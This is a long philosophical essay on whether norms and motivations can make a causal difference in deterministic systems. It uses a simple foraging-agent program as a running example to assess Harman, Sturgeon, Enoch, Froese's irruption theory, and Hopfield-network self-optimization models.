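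Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the ideas of Dennett and List to agents built on language models. One of his main examples is Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, setting itself tasks and writing code to carry them out. Martela thinks we need to describe such a system as having goals, facing alternatives, and controlling its actions by its intentions, and he concludes that it has what he calls functional free will. He does not claim that its actions escape physical causes, so fixing the random seeds of the model and the game would not affect his argument. But the argument relies on these descriptions being useful, and someone like Villalobos would say that useful descriptions can still be projections.

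### Two laws in one deterministic system

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) try to go beyond difference-making by giving the agent a law of its own without abandoning determinism.

Ohmura and colleagues start with a physical state x and a higher-level property X that supervenes on it, so that X = b(x) for some function b. If the next physical state depends on both x and X, we can replace X with b(x), and the next state then depends on x alone. They conclude that X has no causal power. By this argument, the modified forager's need to turn back would have no causal power either, because we can always write the energy and the cell number in its place.

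This conclusion doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would show that the forager's energy has no effect on where the forager goes. Its energy is also a function of the bits in the computer's memory. Changing a variable can make a difference even if we can leave that variable out of the equations.

Ohmura and colleagues then add a list that does not supervene on x. The list specifies an equation that the lower level should satisfy. For example, the lower level might contain two neural networks, and the list might require that applying them in either order gives the same result. The difference between the two results is an error, which feedback reduces by changing the networks. A separate law changes the list from time to time, giving the networks a new equation to satisfy. Because the list can change while x stays the same, we can intervene on the list directly. The law that changes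 the list is supposed to play the role of the "I" that initiates actions.

Neither law contains a random term, so the physical state and the list together form one larger state with one fixed rule for what comes next, which is a deterministic simulation. Ohmura and colleagues call their view agent determinism. They also accept the causal closure of the physical world, and accuse Kim of confusing it with the claim that each level is closed by itself.

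But a real system has to store the list in a brain or a computer's memory. If that storage counts as part of the physical state, the list supervenes on that state, and Ohmura and colleagues' own argument implies that the list has no causal power. The list is independent only because of how they divide the levels. The law for the list also resembles the second program that sometimes reverses the forager's direction, which Froese would regard as another mechanism. The system can generate new targets, but Ohmura and colleagues admit that it is not yet fully clear how it could determine which goals are meaningful.

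## Whether the norm itself or the agent's response to it does the causing

At step 4, the two foragers are in the same cell with the same energy, but the one with θ = 6 turns back and the one with θ = 4 walks on. If the standard is survival, only turning back is right. In a loose sense, the foragers accept opposite rules, and each acts on the rule it accepts. Everyone in this debate agrees that a forager's threshold affects where it goes. They disagree about whether the correctness of one of the rules also makes a causal difference.

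A rule's correctness doesn't seem to help explain the moves, because each forager's energy and threshold already explain them. We can reverse which rule is correct without changing any move either forager makes before it next eats. Suppose that once both foragers have left, the food at cell 0 turns to poison and fresh food appears at cell 6 and every sixth cell after that. The forager with θ = 6 still turns round at cell 4 and walks back to cell 0, where the food kills it. The forager with θ = 4 still walks on, reaches cell 6 with 4 units of energy, eats, and continues this way indefinitely.

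Correctness helps explain which forager survives, and selection can then make the correct rule more common. But this explains what followed the turn, or where the rule came from, rather than the turn itself.

The same seems to be true of people. Suppose one nurse believes that lying to a frightened patient would be wrong and tells the truth, while another believes that kindness requires the lie and tells it. We would explain what each nurse said by citing what that nurse believed, and we would cite the same beliefs whichever nurse was right.

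### Harman's challenge

The philosopher Gilbert Harman turned this idea into a general challenge in *Ethics and observation* (1977). In his example, you come round a corner, see some children set fire to a cat, and immediately think they are doing something wrong. To explain why you thought this, we may have to assume that the children really are burning a cat and that you have certain moral views. We don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong.

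Harman contrasts this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of his thought includes a real proton, which caused the trail. If his training and expectations alone could explain the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence for a proton. Harman thinks moral judgments are no evidence for moral facts, because the judge's psychology seems to explain them completely.

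Harman also considers children who burn the cat *because* it is wrong. He thinks their belief that it is wrong explains the act, and that the wrongness itself probably only appears to explain it. As in the case of the nurses, accepting a norm moves people whether or not the norm is correct.

According to a Harvard lecture handout (2022), Harman's challenge has to cover more than moral judgments. He accepts mathematics because we need it to explain physical observations, and we could have a similar reason to accept moral facts if they explained something other than a moral judgment. His argument therefore depends on the claim that we don't need moral facts to explain *any* non-moral fact. This broader claim is also the relevant one for the forager, since its change of direction is a non-moral fact.

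Harman allows that some evaluative facts may explain things, because he thinks it quite plausible that they reduce to facts about functions. A watch agrees with the time announcements on the radio because it keeps accurate time. Its being a good watch may explain nothing further, but perhaps its goodness consists in facts like that. He says a heart's function depends on its role in sustaining the larger system, which is close to the enactive account of biological norms. He sees a problem when interests conflict, as when a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one, because no function determines how to weigh the five against the one. The forager has at most one interest, so a good threshold could simply be one that gets it home alive.

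### Sturgeon's test

Nicholas Sturgeon, a defender of moral facts, replied with a test, quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009). To find out whether an assumption matters to why something happened, we imagine that the assumption is false. If it is irrelevant, the same thing should still happen, and our explanation should be no worse. Sturgeon grants for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and asks whether they are irrelevant in this sense. One of his examples is that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved.

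The test also seems to favour Sturgeon in the case of the cat. Moral facts supervene on natural ones, so the children would have had to do something different for their act not to have been wrong. In Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), they pet the cat instead of burning it. You would then not have thought they were doing wrong, so the wrongness was relevant to your thought.

Harman might object that we should keep the burning fixed and take away only its wrongness. Sturgeon answers that if our moral views are even roughly true, there is no such situation. Assuming that those views are false would be unfair, because we wouldn't need protons to explain the physicist's thought either if his theory were false.

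This is a fair reply, but whether correctness passes the test depends on what else we imagine to be different. The forager with θ = 6 turned round at cell 4. If turning round had not been right because the food was poisonous, the forager would still have turned round, so correctness fails the test. If it had not been right because the forager had plenty of energy left, the forager would have walked on, so correctness passes.

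The test can also pass things that have no effect. The red light merely accompanies low energy, but it passes because the forager would have walked on if the light had been off. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, discusses the test's limitations but still argues that moral properties are indispensable to explanation.

### Explaining an effect without producing it

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued that a property can explain an effect even though something else produces it. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Some particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack. But the temperature also explains why the glass cracked, because at that temperature some molecule or other was bound to hit it hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs* for the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that the machinery produces.

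The modified forager, which steps outwards only if its energy is greater than its cell number plus 2, is a good candidate for such an explanation. At cell 6 with energy 7, it needs to turn back to get home. Those two numbers produce the turn. The need programs for the turn, because any forager of this design that has the need must have some combination of energy and cell number that sends it back. List and Menzies would count the need itself as the cause, whereas Jackson and Pettit can say that only the numbers produce the turn, which makes their view easier to combine with causal closure.

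Kim thinks this concedes his point. On his view, a property that programs for an effect may indicate that a suitable cause is present, but it has no causal power of its own. Whether that is a serious loss depends on whether we wanted the norm to cause the forager's return home or only to help explain it. The need still explains more than the numbers 6 and 7 do.

It is less clear that program explanation gives correctness a role. If the food at cell 0 turned to poison, the modified forager would still go home when its energy ran low. So its need *to get home* programs for its turn, and whether getting home is good for it makes no difference to the turn. For that to make a difference, we would have to build a forager that could detect the poison and stay away. We could keep making such improvements, and each would make the forager respond to more of the facts on which correctness depends.

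The moral philosopher Alex Miller considered program explanation as a reply to Harman. The reply is that the wrongness of burning the cat ensures that the act has some natural feature, such as causing pain for fun, and this feature produces your thought. Miller argued that the reply fails, but Mark Nelson and Paul Bloomfield argued that it succeeds, because only a program explanation fully explains why a relevant claim about what would otherwise have happened is true. Field (2010) sides with Miller and denies that we need a program explanation for this. Even if Nelson and Bloomfield are right, anyone who doubts that there are moral facts will also doubt that wrongness ensures anything, so the reply may persuade only people who already believe in them.

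### Good reasoning and its causes

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood gives normative facts a more direct role. When a person reasons, considering some premises causes her to accept a conclusion, but premises can also cause this without any reasoning. A juror might read that the accused was near the scene with a stolen key, and conclude that he is guilty because she sees that this supports his guilt. Or the word "key" might remind her of a landlord she hated, and she might decide out of irritation that the accused is guilty. The same premises lead to the same conclusion in both cases, but she reasons from the evidence only in the first. Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains.

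Wedgwood's solution in *The normative force of reasoning* (2006) requires certain normative facts to be causes. Roughly, the juror is reasoning if the evidence leads her to the conclusion because it makes the conclusion rational to accept. Wedgwood argues that this is compatible with plausible forms of naturalism.

Harman's strategy suggests a reply that uses another juror, who always reasons badly. He accepts that burglars wear gloves, hears that the accused wears gloves, and concludes as smoothly as anyone that the accused is a burglar. If the pattern of inference he accepts explains his conclusion, the pattern a good reasoner accepts should explain hers, and the fact that her pattern is *good* seems to add nothing to the explanation.

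But correct norms and accepted norms may be harder to separate here. Wedgwood's *The nature of normativity* (2007) connects the nature of a concept with basic rules of rationality for using it. If a person never showed any tendency to draw the right conclusions from sentences with "if", we would doubt that he meant *if* by the word. On this view, the correct rules help to determine which thoughts people have, so we can't freely change which rules are correct while leaving everyone's thoughts the same. This is the best reason to think that correctness contributes something to thought that acceptance alone does not. It applies much less clearly to the forager, because we can describe everything about its threshold without crediting it with any concept, which leaves no content for a rule of rationality to help determine.

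### Norms that are real and do nothing

David Enoch accepts that normative facts have no effects but still believes they exist. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he defends normative truths that do not depend on our attitudes and are not identical with natural facts. He rejects the assumption that we should believe only in what helps to explain things. Scientists believe in electrons because they need electrons for their explanations. Enoch argues that we similarly need normative truths to deliberate, since someone deciding what to do is looking for an answer that her choice doesn't simply make true. He thinks deliberating is as unavoidable for us as explaining.

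If normative truths never affect us, as Enoch holds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our beliefs about them were often true. He answers that natural selection has favoured beliefs that help us survive, and that survival is at least somewhat good. So these beliefs tend to be true, even though their truth never influenced anyone.

A population of foragers shows how this could work. Selection removes the thresholds that don't bring a forager home alive. If it is good for foragers to survive, the remaining thresholds are mostly good ones, even though the goodness of survival didn't have to remove any foragers. One could object that Enoch has to assume a normative truth, that survival is good, to explain how we come to have true normative beliefs. He thinks some assumption of this kind is legitimate, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are normative truths.

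### What "as such" assumes

The claim that norms make no difference can mean different things. On Enoch's view, norms cause nothing, and adding thermal noise to the forager would not change that, but this is no reason to stop believing in norms. If the forager's norm is identical with a fact about its organisation, the claim is false, because the norm has all the effects of that fact, and determinism doesn't remove them. For a defender of program explanation, norms don't produce behaviour but may still explain it. A fixed rule helps this view, if anything, because a need that only made turning back more likely would ensure less. Wedgwood's solution applies even if the premises were certain to lead to the conclusion, because it depends on why they led there.

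Determinism is an obstacle only if we assume both that the norm is distinct from every natural fact about the agent and that it must affect the agent's movements in a way those facts don't already settle. Froese builds both assumptions into the phrase "as such". His axiom is that motivations as such make a difference to the material basis of behaviour, which rules out Enoch's inert norms. He also says that identifying a motivation's effects with those of some material property weakens this axiom, which rules out the identity view. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi use the term "mental impotence" for the inability of the subjective to make a difference "over and above the objective".

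Froese needs a better reason for the distinctness assumption than the fact that talk of motivations differs from talk of neurons. One possible defense is that a complete description of the forager's energy and position always leaves open whether the forager *ought* to turn back. Harman discusses an argument of this form about morality and finds it invalid. Somebody who knows no chemistry can wonder whether water is H₂O, but this doesn't show that water is anything else.

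His main reason is our own experience of acting, but this experience doesn't distinguish correct norms from accepted ones. The nurse who wrongly thinks she should lie has just as strong a sense of acting for a reason as the nurse who rightly tells the truth. At most, this experience supports the claim that what people accept, want and feel has effects.

Froese could agree, since the motivations he lists include goals, beliefs, desires and feelings, all of which can be misguided, and he and Taguchi write of *subjective* norms. He doesn't have to claim that correctness moves anybody. He can say that Harman explains the children's act by their belief, and that his own question is how a belief, as a belief rather than a brain state, could move their hands.

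That reply leaves his question open, but it also limits what an answer could explain. Froese holds that motivations act on the body by loosening the constraints on its processes, and that the resulting changes have an arbitrary direction. The body then settles into suitable behaviour because evolution, development and learning have attuned it to its surroundings. If so, when a thirsty animal walks to water, its thirst as such may help to explain why it stopped what it was doing, but its attuned body explains why it went towards the water.

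## Whether indeterminism would give norms a role

If a fixed rule prevents a distinct norm from making a causal difference, an obvious remedy is to make the rule indeterministic. Froese's irruption theory is the most developed attempt at this. Froese claims that an agent's motivations make its own body less predictable, which goes further than saying that nature contains some chance. He calls what the motivations add "irruption", from the Latin for bursting in.

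### Axioms, hypothesis and theses

Froese starts from three axioms:

1. **Motivational efficacy.** Motivations as such affect the material processes that underlie what an agent does.
2. **Incomplete materiality.** Nobody can measure how they do this.
3. **Underdetermined materiality.** The material basis of an agent's behaviour does not fully determine that behaviour.

Our experience of acting for reasons supports motivational efficacy. Physiology supports incomplete materiality, since however closely we examine a body, we find only bodily processes. These two axioms seem incompatible, because if motivations move bodies, we should be able to observe them doing so, but Froese thinks they would conflict only if we could feel how an intention works on the body, or if the body were deterministic. We can't feel how an intention works, since when we lift a finger, it simply rises, and no amount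 of attention reveals the neurons involved. Underdetermined materiality rules out the other condition by denying that the body is deterministic.

His working hypothesis is that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. He argues roughly that if a motivation has an effect of its own, the effect must appear as a material change, because instruments register nothing else. Earlier material conditions cannot account for this change, since it would then be their effect and not the motivation's. The change therefore looks like noise to anyone who has only the instruments.

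A reviewer was puzzled that irruptions could be random, since they should correlate with motivations if motivations cause them. Froese replied that irruptions are random only relative to past measurements of the body. Someone who also knew when the agent was making an effort would see the noise increase at those moments.

Three theses describe what a living body must be like for this to work:

- **Irruption:** the body is incomplete, so motivations can affect it by making its states less determined.
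- **Scalability:** the body is poised to amplify microscopic irruptions until they affect behaviour.
- **Attunement:** the body responds to amplified irruptions in ways that suit its situation.

Froese needs scalability because he expects irruptions to be extremely small; he thinks somebody would have noticed larger ones. He borrows Jonas's example of a cone balanced on its tip, which the slightest nudge will topple. In a real body, chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, could amplify irruptions in a similar way.

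Attunement has the harder job, since irruptions have no direction of their own.

### A forager with motivated noise

Suppose a device that measures thermal noise makes some of the forager's steps random. On a random step, the forager ignores line 1 of its program and goes either way with equal chance, except at cell 0, where it can only go out. For an unmotivated forager, 1% of steps are random, and for a motivated one, 10% are. Half of these steps go the way the rule would have sent it, so the chance of a wrong step is 0.5% for an unmotivated forager and 5% for a motivated one.

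We can work out how likely each forager is to die on its first trip:

| Forager | Unmotivated (1% random steps) | Motivated (10% random steps) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 6 | 2% | 16% |
| θ = 4 | 99.5% | 94% |
| Steps out only if energy is greater than cell number plus 4 | 0.02% | 1.9% |

The forager with θ = 6 normally gets home with 2 units of energy, and a single wrong step on the way back uses them up, so noise harms it a lot. The forager with θ = 4 has a fatal habit, so disrupting the habit can only help, although most of the survivors just happen to turn round right next to the food. The last forager compares its energy with its distance from home and keeps a larger reserve, so it can survive one wrong step. With 10% noise, it does about as well as the forager with θ = 6 does with 1%.

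So the forager's organisation determines whether being motivated helps it or kills it, and what it wants makes no difference. If one forager wants to get home, another wants to explore, and each desire raises the noise to 10%, the two will behave in the same way on average as long as they have the same rule.

The row for θ = 4 suggests a better case for Froese. Noise is useful when a habit is failing, and an agent in trouble may well be more strongly motivated than one at ease. If so, irruptions would tend to come when a habit needs breaking up, and motivation would have some influence over when behaviour changes. Froese cites Ashby, who explained adaptive behaviour as the result of arbitrary changes in an unstable system that continue until it reaches a stable arrangement. But in Ashby's account, physical conditions make the old arrangement unstable and the new one stable, so the search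 works without any motivation as such.

### Whether the exclusion argument returns

Once the forager has taken a random step, its cell, its energy and the rule govern what follows. If it then gets home, Kim can say that these were enough and that the forager's need to get home added nothing. Kim's argument, which irruption theory was supposed to escape, therefore seems to apply again at the attunement stage.

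In *Irruption and Absorption*, Froese (2024) comes close to accepting this. He treats the mind as a hidden "black box" coupled to the body. In his example, he feels tension in his back and stretches his arms to relieve it. His desire widens the range of things his body might do. The body's self-organising processes, together with what the surroundings allow, then select the stretch. He thinks free action needs indeterminacy to open up possibilities, but he agrees with determinists that we don't directly control which action we end up with.

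This version adds an influence of matter on the mind, which Froese calls absorption. When absorption occurs, he expects measurable differences in the body to decrease, because some of the body's activity has gone into making a difference that nobody can observe. Acting and perceiving should therefore interfere with each other. He applies this to skilled athletes who "choke" when they start to monitor their own movements. Their awareness increases, and their movements become less fluid and varied.

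Absorption might explain how a desire comes to be about something, as the desire to stretch is about a tense back. But it doesn't help the desire to produce a stretch, because the black box outputs only noise, even though it can take in a good deal of information about the body's condition.

Froese replies that irruptions may have helped to attune the body in the first place. In some network models, occasional arbitrary resets combined with simple learning lead to better-coordinated states. Past motivations would then be part of the reason a person's body is reliable. *Tom Froese*, a page about his work from his institute, OIST, concludes that we are justified in trusting our bodies because the whole history of our interactions has shaped our behaviour. But the earlier irruptions had no direction either. The learning rule and the surroundings determined which changes lasted, so the same question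 arises at every earlier stage.

Froese and colleagues also propose a dynamic exclusion principle. While the meaning of a situation is affecting a living system, physiology appears to have no effect of its own, and vice versa. They compare this with Pauli's exclusion principle in physics, by which two electrons cannot occupy the same quantum state. If the principle applied to the forager, motivation would cause the random steps and the program would cause the rest. The need and the state would then never compete to cause the same step, as they do in Kim's argument. Motivations would still have some effect, which is all that the axiom of motivational efficacy requires. But the forager gets home mainly by steps that the program directs, so this division would not let a norm explain why behaviour meets it.

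### Determined or merely lucky

Philosophers who believe that we have free will, and that we couldn't have it in a deterministic world, are called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics). They face an old dilemma. If earlier states determine what an agent does, the agent can't make a difference. If they don't, the same agent in exactly the same state might do either of two things, and nothing about the agent explains which one it does.

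When the motivated forager with θ = 6 is one cell from home with 3 units of energy, it steps home and eats in nineteen cases out of twenty. Otherwise it steps outwards and can no longer survive. A forager that dies this way was in the same state as one that lived, so its death seems to be bad luck rather than something it did.

Froese thinks irruption theory avoids both sides of the dilemma because the noise comes from the agent's own motivations. He connects this with a challenge from the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues. If random fluctuations in the brain trigger a voluntary movement, anyone who says the agent started it has to explain why the "noisy trigger" belongs to the agent. Froese answers that the agent's involvement increased the fluctuations.

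This is a reasonable answer to the question of whose noise it is. We hold a speeding driver responsible for a crash even if chance played a part, because he raised the risk. But the forager's motivation explains only why a wrong step had a 5% chance instead of 0.5%. It doesn't explain why the forager went the right way when it did. Acting for a reason seems to require more than raising the chance of both good and bad departures from habit.

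*Mental agency, phenomenology, and irruption theory* applies irruption theory to free will and assumes that libertarian intuitions need to be accounted for, including the principle that a free agent could have done otherwise. Someone who accepts List's argument that agents can have alternatives in a deterministic world would say that this intuition is no reason to look for noise.

### Chance proposes and the agent selects

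The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell uses randomness differently in *Free Agents* (2023). He defends a two-stage model, an idea that goes back to the psychologist William James. Random variation generates possible actions, and the organism then selects among them in light of its goals. Froese and colleagues quote Mitchell's view that general variability in neural networks can push them "out of the ruts of habit", but that individual quantum events don't determine what an organism does. The two-stage model makes the charge of luck less worrying, because chance operates before the choice.

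We can build a forager that tosses a coin at each step to pick a direction, but takes an outward step only if it could still get home afterwards. It wanders unpredictably and never starves. Its safety comes entirely from the check, since the coin only varies its path. It would be just as safe if a seeded generator replaced the coin, so if a norm has a role in this forager, that role is in the check, which needs no indeterminism.

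Froese has made a similar concession about the benefits of noise. When a reviewer asked how computer models could support irruption theory, since computers are not underdetermined, Froese answered that the models show the downstream effects of noise, and that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the noise has a deterministic source. This is a fair defence of the models, but it also means that a deterministic simulation can have whatever benefits noise brings to an agent's behaviour.

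In Mitchell's two-stage model, the agent's reasons make the selection, whereas in Froese's irruption theory, motivations increase the variation and the body selects. Mitchell's model is closer to what we ordinarily mean by acting for a reason. But Mitchell needs to explain what makes the selection the agent's own, since Kim can ask whether the physical state was enough to produce it.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to provide one. They want to avoid the problem of the "disappearing agent": if a particular belief or brain event causes an action, the agent as a whole seems to have no part in it. They list eight criteria for a system that causes things as a whole, each of which comes in degrees. It should:

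- be physically distinct from its surroundings
- persist over time
- be active without outside prompting
- be so integrated that no isolated part determines its behaviour
- be indeterministic at the lowest level
- have higher-level states that many different low-level states can realise
- have a history that explains why it responds as it does
- have norms that belong to the agent as a whole

They use bacteria to illustrate integration. A standard diagram shows a single pathway from a food receptor to the motor that moves the cell. But the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how the pathway works, and experimenters get the simple picture only by holding that state fixed.

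Potter and Mitchell regard low-level indeterminacy as necessary but not sufficient. As they read quantum theory, even a complete microscopic description leaves open what a system will do next, and they think this leaves room for higher levels to influence the outcome. Natural selection and learning can then build structures that steer the organism towards what is good for it. Most neurons, for example, fire if they receive enough signals within a short period, regardless of the exact timing of each signal. Many arrangements of signals therefore have the same effect, so Potter and Mitchell credit the effect to the pattern these arrangements share. They add that a neuron responds to this pattern because of what it has meant for the organism or its ancestors.

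Potter and Mitchell's account explains well how a higher-level pattern can be a cause, but most of it would hold equally well in a deterministic world. Line 1 of the forager's program sends a forager with θ = 6 home whether its energy is 5 or 4, just as the neuron's response doesn't depend on exact timing. List and Menzies used the same kind of reasoning while assuming determinism, so Potter and Mitchell's argument seems to make indeterminacy unnecessary.

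Indeterminism might be necessary for some other reason. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a recent paper on the integrated information theory of consciousness, argues that a system must have a repertoire of alternatives in order to exist for itself, so it needs some indeterminism, balanced by enough determinism to give its states definite effects. This is a requirement for a system to have causal power of its own, but it doesn't explain how a norm would influence which alternative occurs.

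### How reasons would act as causes

A reviewer of *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* agreed with Froese and Taguchi that a nondeterministic view of nature is necessary, but pointed out that it doesn't explain how reasons and norms act as causes. Another reviewer imagined an artificial agent that uses quantum models to make decisions but still doesn't understand what its actions mean. Froese and Taguchi accepted that this example shows indeterminacy is not sufficient, but still considered it necessary.

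When a reviewer of the 2023 paper asked how consciousness could actually affect behaviour, Froese said he believed that nobody could give a precise account even in principle, because it would have to cross between two domains that cannot be reduced to each other. He builds on this in the black-box version, where he accepts that the relation between mind and matter is unintelligible and proposes to study its measurable effects. He distinguishes this from "mysterianism", the view that humans cannot solve the mind–body problem, because his approach is supposed to lead to experiments.

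It is generally fine to measure an effect before anyone can explain it. Newton could not say what gravity was, but his law related the force on an apple to masses and distances, and it gave the direction the apple would fall. Irruption theory relates the strength of a motivation to the amount of noise in the body. It contains no relation between what a motivation is *about* and what the body does, which is what the reviewers of both papers were asking for.

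### If physics fixes the probabilities

The other serious objection concerns the increase in the share of random steps from 1% to 10%. Suppose the laws of physics, applied to the forager and its noise device, give each step a 1% chance of being random. We would then expect about 10 random steps in 1,000, and very rarely more than 20, but the motivated forager takes about 100.

A hungry forager's circuits might run hotter and make the device noisier, in which case the physical state fixes the chance at 10% and the motivation as such adds nothing. If instead nothing physical has changed and the motivated forager still takes ten times as many random steps, the laws give the wrong probabilities for motivated agents. So a norm that is distinct from the physical facts must either change the probabilities the laws give or make no difference.

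This choice remains even if the effect is very small. Amplification could explain how a tiny departure from the expected probabilities affects behaviour, but it would not remove the departure.

Perhaps a norm could work within the probabilities instead. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes irruption theory as allowing conscious experience to have an influence where several futures are physically permissible. It places the theory beside two older proposals that locate the mind's influence in quantum events. Beck and Eccles proposed that mental units act on the brain through quantum tunnelling, while Penrose and Hameroff's proposal relies on quantum processes in tiny structures inside neurons. But physics also assigns a probability to each permissible future.

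Motivation would also alter the probabilities if it changed only the direction of the random steps and not their number. Suppose it steered the forager towards home when its energy was low and outwards when its energy was high. Over a long run, half the steps might still go each way, but the chance of a step towards home would depend on the forager's energy instead of always being even. Froese in any case denies that irruptions can steer.

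Froese and colleagues draw on the physicist Karl Svozil, who holds that an influence of this kind would have to "employ gaps in the intrinsic laws of the universe". A chance event leaves a gap in that nothing determines its outcome. But the laws still fix the probability of that outcome, and irruption theory requires the probability to change.

Nobody has calculated the quantum probabilities for a living brain and compared them with what the brain does, so defenders of irruption theory can correctly reply that observation has not ruled out a small departure from those probabilities. But the theory then has to assume that physics is incomplete for living things, which is a much bigger commitment than accepting the indeterminism that physicists already recognise.

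Potter and Mitchell don't have to make that bet. In their account, the structures that carry an organism's norms are part of its physical state, so the chances assigned by the laws already depend on those structures. The structures could play the same role in a deterministic world, where the laws would assign every possible next step a chance of either 0 or 1.

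## What noise and entropy measurements can show

The four positions do not differ on any number in the forager's run, so a longer or more exact record could not show which is right. Only Froese's position includes a prediction about living bodies, which is that their activity becomes less predictable as they become more motivated. He supports this with computer models in which disturbance helps a system adapt, and with recordings from human brains.

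### A network that learns from disturbance

The main model starts from a Hopfield network, a set of simple artificial neurons that each have a state of +1 or −1. Every neuron has a weighted connection to every other. A positive weight is a constraint that two neurons should match, and a negative weight is a constraint that they should differ. To update a neuron, the program multiplies each of the other neurons' states by the connecting weight and adds up the results. The neuron becomes −1 if the total is negative and +1 otherwise. As Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, explain, such a network always settles into a stable state if its weights are the same in both directions. That state is a local minimum of the network's energy,

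E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

where s_i and s_j are the states of two neurons, w_ij is the weight between them, and the sum covers all pairs in both orders. Energy is low when the network satisfies most of its constraints. But a local minimum may be far from the best arrangement, and the network has no way out of it.

Watson and colleagues found that a network can often do better by repeating three steps, which *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* sets out:

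1. **Reset.** Give every neuron a random state.
2. **Relax.** Update the neurons until the network settles.
3. **Learn.** Add a small amount δ to the weight between two neurons if their states match, and subtract δ if they differ. This is Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

Learning changes the constraints, so a network could seem to improve just because its problem had become easier. To prevent this, *Unsupervised Learning Facilitates Neural Coordination Across the Functional Clusters* calculates the energy from the original weights.

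A network of six neurons can show how the procedure works. The neurons form two groups of three, with a weight of 2 between neurons in the same group and 1 between neurons in different groups. The energy is lowest, at −21, when all six neurons match. But the network can also get stuck at an energy of −3, with one group at +1 and the other at −1. It gets stuck because each neuron's two partners hold it in place with a combined strength of 4, while the three neurons in the other group pull the opposite way with a combined strength of 3.

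The network has 64 possible starting states. If we update the neurons in a fixed order, one group after the other, 56 of these states lead to full agreement and 8 lead to the split. Suppose the network now learns, with δ = 0.02. Each time it reaches agreement, all the weights grow by the same amount. This strengthens the pull between groups more than the pull within them, because each neuron is pulled by three neurons in the other group and only two in its own. Each time the network reaches the split, the balance shifts five times as far in the opposite direction, but agreement is seven times as common. After roughly 200 resets, the pull between groups is usually stronger. The split is then no longer stable, and every starting state leads to agreement.

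Over the three steps, the network strengthens whatever arrangement it has just reached, and no step calculates the energy or depends on whether the arrangement is good. This works because more starting states lead to the better arrangement. Weber and colleagues point out that, depending on the original weights and the learning rate, a network may eventually always settle into an arrangement that is not the best.

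The procedure also works in more lifelike networks. *The distribution of inhibitory neurons in the C. elegans connectome facilitates self-optimization* (2020) applied it to a model of a small worm's nervous system, with 1,000 resets each before, during and after learning. The network settled at lower energies once it had learned. *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) extended the procedure to neurons that fire in pulses, and stressed that the network needs enough time to settle between interruptions.

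Froese treats a reset as approximating a very large irruption, which throws the body out of its current state and lets it settle into another. With Weber, Ivan Shpurov and Ikegami, he proposed the network as a model of adaptivity. In their interpretation, the reset corresponds to an organism's need to stay open to energy from its surroundings, and the relaxation to its need to keep a stable structure.

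### Where the disturbance comes from

In ordinary software, a seeded generator supplies the random states, so a second run with the same seed produces the same weights. We can trace every reset to the generator, and calling the generator a motivation would only rename that part of the program.

The resets don't need to look random. In the six-neuron network, we can go through the 64 starting states in order by counting from 0 to 63 in binary and reading each 0 as −1 and each 1 as +1. The split stops being stable after about 180 resets, near the end of the third pass through the list. A device that measures thermal noise would also work if it gave each starting state the same chance. This network needs to visit a wide enough range of starting states, but it doesn't matter whether a generator, a physical device or a counter chooses them.

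Models of this kind support irruption theory's claim that disturbance can help a system adapt, but not its claim that motivation causes the disturbance, because the programmer supplies the disturbance. Froese also cites a network that produces its own resets by staying near a critical point, where a small fluctuation occasionally spreads through the whole system. This is more realistic than a reset from outside, but if the network's own dynamics can trigger the resets, motivation isn't needed to explain them in the model.

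James, Loh and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to people in *The generative role of noise in shaping social habits*. They reinterpret an earlier study in which Jacquelyn Allen-Collinson and John Hockey kept notes on their almost daily runs together for two years. Allen-Collinson is short-sighted and prefers to run where the light is best, so on dark evenings the two had to keep changing sides. Eventually they did this almost without thinking. James and colleagues treat the changing light as noise that helped to produce a useful habit.

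James and colleagues use "noise" for errors, surprises and stress as well as random fluctuations, and they adopt four conditions under which noise can be useful. The system should have several levels, so that a disturbance at one can be used at another. It should have some redundancy, so that one part can make up for another's failure. It should have more than one way to respond, and it should be close enough to a tipping point for small events to have large effects. They find all four conditions in the couple's runs, on timescales from a change in breathing to a marriage. But they studied only one couple, did not measure noise or compare the couple with other runners, and describe their application of these ideas as speculative.

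Street lighting is also a poor model of an irruption, because it comes from outside the runners. James and colleagues also give examples of noise from within the body, which are closer to what Froese has in mind. They suggest that sighs, yawns and stretches interrupt a settled state of the body and so allow it to change. They may be right, but a sigh could have this benefit even if a purely physiological process caused it.

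### What entropy measures

Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Froese suggests measuring irruptions by how surprising recordings of the brain and body are, given past recordings. The closest standard quantity is the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about a signal's next value, given its past values. The forager with θ = 6 shows that not every entropy measure captures this kind of surprise.

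Suppose we record only which cell the forager is in. It spends one step in eight at cell 0, one in eight at cell 4, and two in eight at each cell in between. The entropy of this distribution is 2.25 bits, so the forager's states are fairly diverse. But the entropy rate is 0, because the forager repeats the same loop and anyone who has watched it long enough can predict its next cell.

Other measurements can show whether a process has a direction in time. The forager's energy falls one unit at a time from 10 to 3, then jumps back to 10 when it eats. If we played a recording backwards, the energy would climb slowly and drop suddenly, which never happens in the run. Physicists say such a process breaks detailed balance, meaning that some changes occur more often in one direction than in the other, and they use this to estimate how much entropy a process produces. The forager's loop is completely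 predictable even though it is as irreversible as a process can be.

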